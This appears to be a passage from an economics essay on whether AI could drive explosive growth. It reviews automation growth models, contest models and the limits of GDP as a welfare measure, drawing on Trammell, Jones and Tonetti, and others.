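Developers still had to review the code, decide what belonged in the product and prepare it for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.25, if code accounts for half the cost of a stage of production, unlimited free code would raise that stage's output by at most 26 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/3)) with the same human effort.

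Users were another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the three stores. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

The 17-fold increase exaggerates the gain at the start of the chain, because AI tools often write longer code than people do. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, in which case 30 per cent understates the gain at the end. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use. Still, the ratio between 180 and 30 is large, and it explains how people can feel that their industry has been transformed when what it sells hasn't changed much.

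### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Economists can expect rapid technological progress and still doubt forecasts of explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and believe an explosion in capabilities is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet 40,000 dollars against growth of 15 per cent in American GDP per person in any year up to 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

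They accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour, but argue that five assumptions behind this result must all hold in practice.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Firms are slow to adopt AI or reorganise around it |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | Spending shifts to messy jobs, personal services and goods that need scarce materials |
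| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Displaced workers have no income |
| AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value | Attackers gain more from AI than defenders |
| AI automates research and technology grows explosively | New ideas become harder to find |

There is good evidence that automation is not yet fast across the whole economy. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms were using AI only lightly or not at all in 2026, although adoption was growing quickly. The assumption about spending is again about Quiggin's elasticity. If spending moves away from the goods and services that machines make cheap, rapid progress in producing them comes to add little to growth.

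A less familiar worry is that there will be too few buyers for what machines can produce. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates this with an island economy that produces fish and coconuts. When owners automate fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, still earn wages and can afford more fish. Once somebody invents a coconut harvester, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, or 200 units in all, so machines that could produce 10,000 units stand idle.

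The result follows because the island's owners never want anything new and no government taxes them to support the workers. Neither is true of real economies. Rich people have so far found plenty of new things to want, and they could also spend their income on building more machines. A collapse in demand is therefore a real risk during a sudden transition, but a weak reason to expect slow growth for decades.

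Moll and Imas may also overstate their case when they say that all five assumptions must hold. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up the change but isn't essential. The assumptions are also probably linked, since AI good enough to automate the whole economy would very likely be good at research too. If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33 per cent. The link between them should make the joint chance higher.

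AI companies have made some of the highest growth forecasts. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year. But Anthropic has also published economic scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, and growth reaches double digits only in the most extreme one.

### Contests in which the gains cancel

Some work is valuable only because it is better than a competitor's. An opinion article in Gulf Times argues that a law firm using AI to search every precedent gains an advantage only until the opposing firm does the same, and the result is an arms race. Marketing departments face a similar problem when they all use AI to write more persuasive advertisements. The article predicts no gain for consumers and no boost to GDP.

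A standard model of contests shows how a huge improvement can vanish. Two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one side makes effort x, the other makes effort y, and each unit costs c, the first side chooses x to maximise

V × x/(x + y) − cx.

The best choice satisfies V × y/(x + y)² = c. Both sides face the same problem, so x = y. Each side therefore chooses x = V/(4c) and spends cx = V/4, which does not depend on the cost of effort, c. In a lawsuit worth $1 million, each side spends $250,000 on research whether an hour's work costs $500 or $50. If AI cuts that cost by 90 per cent, each side does ten times as much research, spends the same amount and still wins half the time.

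Real contests are rarely purely zero-sum. Better legal research may help a court reach the right decision, and an advertisement may tell people about something they want. In cyber security, though, if attackers and defenders improve equally, spending on defence only preserves what people already had, and if attackers improve first, output can fall.

The article says that contests take up a large and probably growing share of economic activity, but gives no figure. If contests were a tenth of the economy and output everywhere else grew by 20 per cent, total output would still grow by 18 per cent. Gains that cancel out could therefore hide a modest improvement in productivity, but not an economic singularity, unless contests absorbed most of the economy's resources.

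### When machines do every task

Each bottleneck discussed so far depends on something machines do not do, or on some limit to what people want from them. The main reply is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make this argument in full in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*.

Start with an ordinary economy, where output depends on labour L and capital K:

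Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3.

If capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function, doubling it while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 23 per cent, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Each further doubling adds less output relative to the capital it takes. Investment alone therefore cannot sustain growth, because the fixed supply of labour holds it back.

Now suppose that firms can build an AI system that does everything a worker does, for c dollars. Labour becomes something that investors can accumulate, like machines. If they double both L and K, output doubles. Let M be the value of the whole stock of machines, AI workers included. If investors keep the mix between the two constant, output is always proportional to M:

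Y = aM.

This is the equation Y = AK from an earlier section, with technology held constant. People again save a share s of output, and a share δ of machines wears out each year, so the stock of machines grows by sY − δM a year. The stock and output therefore both grow at the rate sa − δ. No human task slows this growth, and it does not require technology to improve.

Whether this growth is explosive depends on a, the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines. Jones and Tonetti's capital–output ratio of 2.5 implies that a is about 0.4 today. With 20 per cent saving and 5 per cent wear, growth would be (0.2 × 0.4) − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year, an ordinary rate. At the same saving rate, a would have to be 1.5 for growth to reach 30 per cent a year before wear. Full automation therefore causes explosive growth only if AI workers are cheap compared with what they produce.

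Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth exceeds 30 per cent if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars.

With a saving rate of 20 per cent, an AI worker must cost no more than about 15,000 dollars to meet the model's growth threshold. The estimated cost, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs, is also 15,000 dollars, which leaves no margin. Growth before wear is proportional to c^(−0.7), where c is the cost of an AI worker, so doubling the cost would reduce growth from about 30 per cent to about 18 per cent, and a tenfold increase would reduce it to 6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that wear is small. If chips lost a fifth of their value each year and made up 70 per cent of the capital stock, growth would be about 14 points lower. However, the calculation holds the price of computing constant, while the actual price keeps falling,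 which would raise growth.

Their other argument adds research. If AI also produces new ideas, more output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth then accelerates if

β + λ/φ > 1,

where β measures how much output responds to more machines, and λ/φ how much technology eventually responds to more research. Estimates for the American economy put λ/φ at about 0.32, even allowing for the fact that ideas are getting harder to find. So β need only exceed 0.68. If β is 0.7, the sum is 1.02 and growth accelerates. If scarce land or energy pushes β down to 0.6, the sum is 0.92 and growth slows instead.

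The Foundation for American Innovation thinks this argument proves too much. It says the estimate of 0.32 comes from a world with few researchers and may fall towards zero when there are billions of artificial ones. It also says extra workers face diminishing returns if technology and institutions stay the same. The objection about diminishing returns is right for an economy where something else is fixed, but it does not apply when investors can multiply every important input. The objection about the estimate is harder to dismiss, because nobody has data on research with billions of researchers.

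The reply therefore assumes that machines can do every essential task cheaply, including physical work and building more machines. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* notes that automating remote office work is not enough, because most jobs involve physical action. The reply also assumes that land, energy and raw materials will not tightly limit growth, that governments will allow the expansion, and that people will want the output enough to keep investing. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation or scarce inputs could prevent explosive growth, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

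History gives them some support, but not enough. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu pointed out that growth accelerated after farming spread and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. But those countries could copy existing technology, which an economy at the frontier cannot do.

The two sides disagree more about timing than about theory. Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines take over every task, and Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Growth of 4 per cent a year until 2040, followed by an explosion in 2070, would be consistent with both positions.

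Growth can also be fast before the last weak link is automated. Suppose people must always do tasks that account for 5 per cent of GDP, and machines become infinitely good at the rest. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rise in output of 20^(3/7), or 3.6 times. Spread over 30 years, that is growth of 4.4 per cent a year, close to what Moll and Imas expect. Spread over ten years, it is almost 14 per cent a year, followed by a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a model in which growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. This does not contradict Jones and Tonetti's gain of 19 per cent from automating a third of GDP, because their figure is a one-off rise in the level of output. If it all came in a single year, growth that year would be about 20 per cent.

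## Why growth statistics can miss large gains

Growth statistics can miss large gains because the data are incomplete. Nobody pays for a free app or a home-cooked meal, so neither has a price that statisticians can use. Better surveys can fill in missing prices, but growth statistics could mislead people even if the data were perfect. Real GDP combines the quantities of many goods into a single number, and that number need not track welfare when people shift their spending from one good to another.

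### Goods without a useful price

A free good adds nothing to household consumption in the national accounts. Coyle and Poquiz report in *Making AI Count* (2025) that ChatGPT had about 15.5 million paying subscribers in May 2025 and some 400 million weekly users. More than 95 per cent of users therefore added nothing to measured consumption by using it, however much it helped them.

New goods cause a similar problem even when they are not free. Many of the first buyers would have paid more than the price, and growth figures leave out this surplus. They also leave out home production. GDP includes the cooking of a restaurant meal but not the cooking of the same meal at home. That gap could widen if household robots take over more domestic work, as Coyle and Poquiz expect.

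GDP can even fall when consumers become better off. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a smartphone that replaces a separate phone and camera. Suppose someone buys a $200 phone and a $150 camera every year, then switches to a $200 smartphone that does both jobs. She has everything she had before and saves $150, so her consumer surplus rises by $150 while her contribution to GDP falls by the same amount. Statisticians can correct this by treating the smartphone as a better phone whose true price has fallen, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics began adjusting smartphone prices this way only in January 2018.

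### Paying people to give up Facebook

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, adds the value of new and free goods to GDP. Researchers find out what a free good is worth by offering people money to go without it.

In 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each of 2,885 American Facebook users to make one choice, between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment picked at random from 12 amounts between 1 and 1,000 dollars. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers carried out the choice for one in every 200 of them and monitored the account to check that anyone they paid had stayed away. The median user would have given up Facebook for about 42 dollars a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 54 dollars.

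Facebook was worth about 102 billion dollars to Americans in 2017, at 506 dollars a year for each of 202 million users. It did not exist in 2003, so adding the 102 billion to 2017 GDP raises total growth between those years from 28.8 to 29.5 per cent, or by 0.05 percentage points a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried a method that depends on the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would use the service. They estimated it at 2,152 dollars a year in 2003 prices, which raises the contribution to 0.11 points a year. The result is very sensitive to that price. Two other estimates, which they considered less suitable, give about 0.02 and 0.5 points in the same formula.

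In a smaller experiment, researchers asked 213 students at a Dutch university how much money they would want in exchange for having their phone cameras sealed with tape for a month. The median was 68 euros, with a confidence interval of 34 to 137. In the paper's calculation, the camera adds 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth, but the abstract gives 0.63 for smartphone improvements, so neither figure deserves much weight.

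Slides by Brynjolfsson (2025), also titled *GDP-B*, report preliminary results from a much larger American survey. Together, 24 categories of digital goods gave people a surplus of about 900 dollars a month, or 18 per cent of average income. The total accounts for substitution within a category, such as between two map apps, but not between categories such as social media and news. It may also include some use that people regret, since the slides cite a study that attributes 31 per cent of social media use to a lack of self-control.

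These figures can help test Kurzweil's explanation that the growth he forecast is missing from the statistics because GDP leaves out most of the value of free information products. If the entire surplus had appeared since 2000, and GDP should therefore be 18 per cent higher, growth over those 25 years would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year faster. That is a large gain for ordinary people, but it would raise annual growth only from 2.2 per cent to about 2.9 per cent, far below the nearly 20 per cent that Kurzweil's forecast implied by now.

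Free AI makes little difference either, at least on these early figures. The median respondent in the survey valued ChatGPT at 25 dollars a month. If that were the average for all of America's roughly 270 million adults, the total would be 81 billion dollars a year, or about a quarter of one per cent of GDP. Heavy users may value AI far more than the median, and the models have improved a great deal since early 2025. Still, the estimate would have to be dozens of times too low to hide an economic singularity.

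### Expanded GDP

Hulten and Nakamura (2021) propose a broader correction in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*. They observe that people can become better off by getting more out of what they buy, without buying more. A free app that steers drivers around traffic jams saves them time and petrol, but GDP records only the fall in petrol sales.

Their measure adds the money value of such improvements to GDP. If people get a fraction θ more benefit from the same purchases, then

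expanded GDP = (1 + θ) × GDP.

The fraction θ has two parts, one for better information, as in the traffic app, and one for quality improvements that cost nothing extra to produce. If output per person grows by 2 per cent in a year, better information is worth 0.3 per cent, and unmeasured quality improvements are worth 0.5 per cent, then expanded GDP per person grows by about 2.8 per cent.

Some of the best examples come from medicine. Hulten and Nakamura cite a study in which taking aspirin for 12 weeks after a stroke or ministroke cut the risk of another stroke or a heart attack from 4.3 to 1.9 per cent. They estimate that preventing one such event takes about 40 dollars' worth of aspirin, so almost none of the benefit appears in spending on aspirin.

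θ is hard to estimate because different methods give very different answers. In one survey, people said they would pay an average of 36 dollars a year for search engines. An estimate based on the time people save came to about 500 dollars. It used an experiment in which students took 7 minutes to find answers online and 22 minutes in a library. Experiments that asked how much people would accept to give up search suggested values as high as 5,000 dollars. Some of the gap arises because people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand.

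Adding up separate valuations can also give the wrong total. Someone with two map apps might give up either one for almost nothing but want a lot of money to lose both, so the sum would understate what the two apps are worth together. For goods that work only together, such as a smartphone and mobile internet, the sum would count the same benefit twice.

In a thought experiment, Hulten and Nakamura found that growth could easily be a percentage point higher than the official figure, though they stress that this is not their best guess. Even so, the evidence on missing benefits suggests that official figures understate growth by around one point a year, rather than ten or twenty.

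### The conditions under which real GDP works

Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, believes that the more serious problem would remain even if surveys filled all these gaps. His paper *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) starts with the special case in which real GDP measures welfare exactly.

In that case, everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they become. Welfare can then be measured by an index, U, that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles. Each good's price is proportional to what one more unit of it adds to U, so its share of spending is also the percentage by which U rises when people get 1 per cent more of it. Real GDP growth weights the growth in each good by these same shares, so it equals the growth in U, leaving aside saving, government and trade.

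Since U depends only on what people consume now, the order in which the goods became plentiful makes no difference.

Real people do not have preferences like this. Rich people spend a smaller share of their money on food than poor people do, so the weights in GDP change as incomes rise, and the order in which gains arrive begins to matter. A 10 per cent increase in care adds one percentage point to GDP growth if care accounts for 10 per cent of spending. The same increase adds five points if it comes later, when cheap manufacturing has pushed care up to 50 per cent of spending. Two economies could therefore end up with the same goods but record different growth along the way, which economists call path dependence.

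### A good that doubles every year and hardly counts

A two-good example in Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows how far GDP and welfare can separate. Each person's welfare is

ln(x₁) + x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. Every extra unit of good 2 is as valuable as the last, while each doubling of good 1 adds the same fixed amount.

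1. At first only good 1 exists, and its quantity grows by 2 per cent a year until it reaches one unit per person.
2. A breakthrough then automates all production and also makes good 2 possible. Productivity grows by 30 per cent a year in both goods. People already have enough of good 1, so they put all the extra capacity into good 2. After 14 years of continuous compounding, they have 1 unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2.
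3. From then on, productivity in good 1 doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stops improving. The price of good 1 halves each time its quantity doubles, so it always accounts for 1/67 of spending.

GDP growth in the third stage is therefore

100% × 1/67 + 0% × 66/67 = 1.5% a year,

which is slower than before the breakthrough. If nobody had invented good 2, all the capacity would have gone into good 1 and GDP would have doubled every year. The two histories look like this ten years into the third stage.

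| | Good 2 invented | Good 2 never invented |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of good 1 | 1,024 | about 68,600 |
| Quantity of good 2 | 66 | 0 |
| GDP growth | 1.5% a year | 100% a year |
| Welfare, in units of good 2 | 72.9 | 11.1 |

People are far better off in the economy with slow growth. Better data would not change the result. Nobody wants good 2 at its initial price, so the statistics miss no surplus on the first sales.

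The growth rate of 1.5 per cent describes the third stage fairly well when taken alone. Ten doublings of good 1 raise welfare only from 66 to 72.9, because people already had plenty of it. The mistake is to use GDP to compare the two histories and conclude that the economy without good 2 is doing better.

### String quartets

In another of Trammell's examples, people have only food, which grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. The enjoyment anyone can get from either good is limited, so people spend a growing share of their money on music as food becomes plentiful. GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent, even though nobody has less food and everybody now has music.

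Now suppose that the string quartets stop after 20 years. If growth averaged 3 per cent while they lasted, GDP rose by 81 per cent, compared with 165 per cent had there been no quartets. People now have only the food they would have had anyway. Yet GDP falls even further, rather than rising to the higher figure, because people have lost a good. The same meals therefore correspond to two different levels of real GDP, depending on whether there used to be music.

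### Every good becomes free, and growth never changes

In Trammell's most extreme model, every good has its own singularity. Before time n, one unit of resources produces 1/(n − t) units of good n at time t. Productivity for that good therefore rises ever faster until, at time n, it becomes infinite and the good becomes free. People can get only limited satisfaction from each good, and they have a fixed budget of a quarter of a unit of resources.

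People take as much as they want of the free goods and spend their budget on the ones closest to becoming free. Let i be the time before a good becomes free. The best plan is to buy −ln(i) units of each good with i below 1, and none of the goods that will become free later. The table shows one good as it gets closer to becoming free. A weight of 1 means the good gets an average amount of spending.

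| Time until free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth in quantity, per unit of time | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

The last column is the same for every good, so GDP always grows by 400 per cent per unit of time. The length of a unit is arbitrary. If it is 200 years, GDP grows at a steady 2 per cent a year. As a good approaches its own singularity, its quantity grows explosively, but its share of spending shrinks just fast enough to keep GDP growth constant.

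Books work a little like this. Anyone with an internet connection can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so the supply of old stories has already grown enormously, but people spend their money on new books. Trammell tentatively guesses that a similar pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since population growth slowed. That is plausible, but the model was built to give an exact cancellation, which a real economy may not produce.

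### Why GDP has seemed reliable

Richer countries are usually better places to live, and Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries at the same time and within a country over both short and long periods. But he denies that it must also track differences in prosperity between possible futures.

Suppose output of the first good people invent can grow by 5 per cent a year, the second by 2.5 per cent, the third by 1.67 per cent, and so on. An economy that invents n goods eventually grows by 5/n per cent a year. With one good it grows by 5 per cent, and with five goods by 1 per cent, though people are better off with five. The future with the fastest growth is therefore the worst one, even though the familiar correlations between GDP and welfare still hold. At any given moment, countries with higher GDP can afford more of the goods that exist, recessions hurt, and people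 are richer than their grandparents.

Growth statistics might miss large gains in practice because a fixed number of researchers have to spread their effort over more goods, so each good improves more slowly. But some new goods improve unusually fast, as computer chips did, and these raise growth.

Trammell's argument does little to support the claim that a singularity began in 2026 but has not yet appeared in the growth figures. He thinks the link between growth and prosperity is weak over 20 years or more, but accepts that GDP works well over short periods. The goods people buy have not changed enough since 2022 for path dependence to hide much.

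### Wentworth's version, and the trouble with fixed prices

John Wentworth made a related argument several years earlier in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). He found it hard to believe that American output had grown only about sixfold since 1960, given laptops, smartphones and the internet. He argued that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology has not revolutionised. Once transistors become cheap, they hardly count, while housing still does. He concluded that a smooth GDP curve is almost no evidence about whether AI will take off smoothly, because some goods will not be revolutionised and will dominate the figures afterwards.

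Readers objected that official statistics use chain-weighting, under which transistors counted while people were spending heavily on them. One reader added that a low weight is often correct, because transistors helped plan space missions in 1960, while the extra ones today let people play games in higher definition. Wentworth largely accepted the technical points, but replied that his main conclusions did not treat GDP as a measure of welfare. He was right that a good often loses its weight when it becomes very cheap, but Quiggin's elasticities show that this does not have to happen.

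Wentworth also suggested that people who want to know how strange the future will seem should value its output at today's prices, just as someone in 1960 might have valued today's output at 1960 prices. Trammell disagreed, replying that if somebody invented a cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, GDP at today's prices could grow enormously without the world looking very strange. He makes the same point in his 2026 essay, using oceans of orange juice as the example.

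Real goods cause the same problem. Jess Riedel, who discussed it with Trammell online, noted that a transistor cost roughly 1,000 dollars in 1949 and that factories now make almost 10²¹ a year. At the 1949 price, a year's transistors would be worth nearly 10²⁴ dollars, about ten billion times the world's annual output.

Using final-year prices has the opposite fault. In Trammell's two-good example, ten doublings of good 1 raise output 16-fold at first-year prices, but by only 1.5 per cent in total at final-year prices. Chain-weighting gives an answer between these extremes. It is sensible for measuring growth from one year to the next, but the result depends on the path that prices and quantities take between the first year and the last.

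### Is this only Baumol's effect?

Riedel objected mainly that Trammell had rediscovered Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving industries come to dominate spending. He changed the two-good example so that people could make both goods from the start, with productivity in good 1 always growing faster. They buy only good 1 until they have enough of it, then switch to good 2, and growth slows. The slowdown comes from the assumption that people tire of good 1 but never of good 2, and it requires neither automation nor an invention.

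Riedel therefore thought the past was a reasonable guide. Unless people's tastes happen to change just as AI arrives, faster productivity growth should bring faster GDP growth. As long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies, he expected them to keep GDP growing rapidly until physical limits stopped it.

Trammell was happy to call the effect "basically Baumol", but in his example growth is slow even though machines already do everything. People who use Baumol's effect to argue against explosive growth usually point to something that only humans can do, such as handicrafts, and critics reply that machines will eventually do that too. Trammell also denied that the timing would be a coincidence, because technology that can automate all production would probably also allow people to make new kinds of goods.

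Riedel replied that automation normally means making existing things more efficiently, not inventing new ones. Trammell then changed the title of his post to mention new goods, and agreed that he was describing a possibility, not making a forecast. He said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed automation's boost to growth, and noted that new goods would speed growth up if they improved faster than average.

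Riedel was right that the slowdown in the two-good example depends on treating the goods very differently. That objection has less force against the queue of goods, where people value every good in the same way and each one's productivity explodes in turn. The remaining question is whether people will want much more of what they already have or keep moving on to things that are still scarce. Nobody has useful evidence about the tastes of people a thousand times richer than anyone today.

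### Trammell's own odds

Trammell does not use his argument to predict slow growth. In 2025 he thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10 per cent a year. In 2026 he gave more detailed odds.

His central case is that if machines automate everything, growth will depend on how fast robots can build more robots. He takes the octopus as a guide, since some species can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. This suggests growth rates six or seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher than today's. But he is very unsure how new goods would affect GDP. The middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from one to twelve orders of magnitude above today's rate, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a peak below ten times today's rate.

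He also sees about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently holds growth back before it has risen tenfold. Combining the two gives

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2.

Trammell therefore thinks it equally likely that growth will peak above or below ten times its current rate. American growth is 2.2 per cent, so ten times that is 22 per cent, just above Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent for a singularity. Trammell offers his figures as rough judgments about an eventual peak, not about the next few years.

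Some of the limits he lists are accounting oddities. If rich people spend most of their money on renting a few natural beaches, GDP can hardly grow. Banning beach rentals would remove them from the calculation and make GDP grow explosively, even though people would be worse off.

### Could abundance make GDP fall?

At a conference in March 2026, Altman went further than Trammell and predicted that measures like GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", so society would have to rethink how it measures the quality of life (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He repeated the idea in December.

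Deflation alone cannot lower real GDP, which falls only if people buy less of something. In Trammell's examples, new goods slow growth but do not turn it negative until a good is taken away. Falling prices and abundance are therefore not enough to support Altman's prediction about real GDP.

Free substitutes are a better argument that growth statistics can miss large gains. When people stopped buying encyclopaedias because Wikipedia was free, measured output fell while readers gained. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to have similar effects in medicine and law, where a good chatbot could replace some paid appointments, and they warn that measured output could fall even as welfare rises. But they describe the fall as a possible short-run effect, because people who save money on a lawyer usually spend it on something else, and a lawyer with fewer clients can find other work. Once that happens, output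 recovers.

*AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* presents a model in which GDP also falls while machines have automated only part of production, then rises once they fully replace labour. The model is highly simplified and holds capital fixed, so it shows that a fall is possible but not that it is likely. It also describes a difficult transition rather than a world that has reached abundance.

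For GDP to fall permanently, people would have to produce much less for sale. They might choose more free time: if output per hour doubled but people worked 60 per cent fewer hours, output would fall by 20 per cent. Or they might own robots that cook, teach and make repairs at home, where none of the work counts towards GDP. They would still have to buy the robots, energy and materials, so GDP need not fall even then. Altman's prediction is therefore possible, but it depends on what people do with their time and money, not on deflation. GDP would show the same 20 per cent fall whether people had chosen shorter hours or lost their jobs.

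## Measuring welfare and who receives the gains

Anyone testing a welfare-based definition of the singularity needs a better measure than GDP and has to decide what kind of gain would count. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle observes that most economic research on AI is about how much it will raise productivity, and little is about what the higher productivity would be for. In her view, an invention has economic value only if it meets people's needs, however impressive it is.

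One of Coyle's examples is light. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light, but by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second. Yet electricity generation now makes up only about 2 per cent of British GDP, because people who already have enough light to read gain little from even cheaper light. Coyle similarly expects AI's share of the economy to shrink as people spend more on things that depend on trust and human relationships. She doesn't propose a way to measure how well an economy meets people's needs, but other economists have tried.

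### Consumption, leisure, lifespan and inequality in one index

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, built an index around a thought experiment. Imagine someone who is about to live as a random person in France, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. Now offer them the life of a random American instead, but with everyone's consumption in America cut to a fraction λ of its actual level. The value of λ that makes the two offers equally attractive is France's welfare relative to America's. In its simplest form,

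ln λ = ln(c/c*) + (v − v*) − ½(σ² − σ*²) + u × (e − e*)/e*,

where the starred quantities are American. Here c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, σ measures inequality (the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption), e is life expectancy, and u is the value of a year of life in France, in years of consumption.

*Growth and well-being*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, puts French GDP per person at 67 per cent of the American level in the mid-2000s, and consumption at 60 per cent. But the French lived about three years longer, worked less and had less inequality. The table uses rounded figures and sets u at 4.3.

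| Term | France compared with the United States | Effect on ln λ |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 60% of the American level | −0.51 |
| Leisure | 535 hours of work per person a year, against 877 | +0.10 |
| Inequality | σ of 0.42, against 0.54 | +0.06 |
| Life expectancy | 80 years, against 77 | +0.17 |
| Total | | −0.18 |

A total of −0.18 means that French welfare was a little over 80 per cent of the American level. Jones and Klenow's full calculation, which uses household surveys and also counts inequality in leisure, gives 92 per cent. By either figure, the welfare gap is much smaller than the gap in GDP per person.

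The same formula can compare a country with its own past, so it could be used to test for a singularity. If the test is a fivefold rise in welfare within 20 years, ln λ must rise by 1.6. Abolishing all paid work in America would add only about 0.16, and abolishing inequality about 0.15, so most of the rise would have to come from higher consumption or longer lives. Doubling consumption adds 0.69. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 100 adds 1.25 if a year of life is worth five years of consumption.

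The index also penalises growth that goes mostly to the rich. If consumption follows a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed pattern, the consumption and inequality terms together track the median person's consumption. Average consumption could double without raising the index if σ rose from 0.54 to 1.3.

This index counts every resident of a country equally but excludes people abroad and future generations. It has two weaknesses as a test. It treats any hour without paid work as leisure, so people who lose their jobs seem to gain free time. It also relies on real consumption, and Trammell points out that the path dependence of real consumption carries over to any index built on it.

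### Inferring welfare from interest rates and the price of risk

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, avoid using real consumption. They start with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 workers each accept 1,000 dollars less in wages to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they together give up 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is 10 million dollars.

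The derivation has four steps.

1. Let W be the utility that someone expects from the rest of their life, and m the utility of one extra dollar. A small risk of death q costs them qW, and paying x dollars to avoid it costs them xm. The most they will pay makes these equal, so VSL = x/q = W/m.
2. Therefore W = VSL × m, and the growth rate of W is the growth rate of the VSL plus the growth rate of m.
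3. Nobody can observe m, but saving decisions show how fast it changes. A saver can spend a dollar today or 1 + i dollars next year, where i is the interest rate, and discounts next year's utility at a rate ρ. If they are content with what they save, the two options must be equally good, which means that m grows at about ρ − i.
4. Lifetime utility therefore grows at the rate VSL growth + ρ − i.

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, Trammell and Jones put VSL growth at 6.0 per cent a year, ρ at 1 per cent and the interest rate at 4.7 per cent. Lifetime utility then grew by

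6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 per cent a year,

which makes it about seven times as high after 84 years. If the VSL rose only in proportion to income, the increase is fivefold. The conventional method puts consumption growth into a fixed utility function and finds only a doubling. The new method needs no price index, since it uses only current dollars. New goods, cleaner air and greater freedom all count, provided they make people value their lives more.

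The results depend heavily on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones's baseline adds one percentage point to the rate on Treasury bills (short-term government debt). Without that point, the fivefold increase becomes twelvefold. With four points added, they find that lifetime utility fell by more than half.

The recent figures are also hard to believe. For 1980 to 2024 the formula gives lifetime utility growth of −0.5 per cent a year, a total fall of about a fifth, over a period when Americans gained the internet and much better medicine. The data may be at fault, because the estimates up to 1980 come from the wages of men aged 18 to 30, while the 2024 figure is the Department of Transportation's value for people in general. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubts that much can be learned from combining them.

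Even the large increase before 1980 has other possible explanations. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to the quality of their lives, such as losing their belief in heaven. They may also have come to see jobs like coal mining as more dangerous. Trammell treats the finding as modest evidence for each of five explanations, one of which is that life improved much faster than economists believe.

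The index is awkward as a test for a singularity because rising real interest rates, which Stanford's tracker counts as a sign of transformation, reduce measured welfare growth in Trammell and Jones's formula. Savers who demand 10 per cent interest expect an extra dollar to be worth much less to them next year. The VSL would then have to grow by 9 per cent a year just to keep measured lifetime utility constant. Good estimates of the VSL are too rare to show whether it grows that fast from one year to the next.

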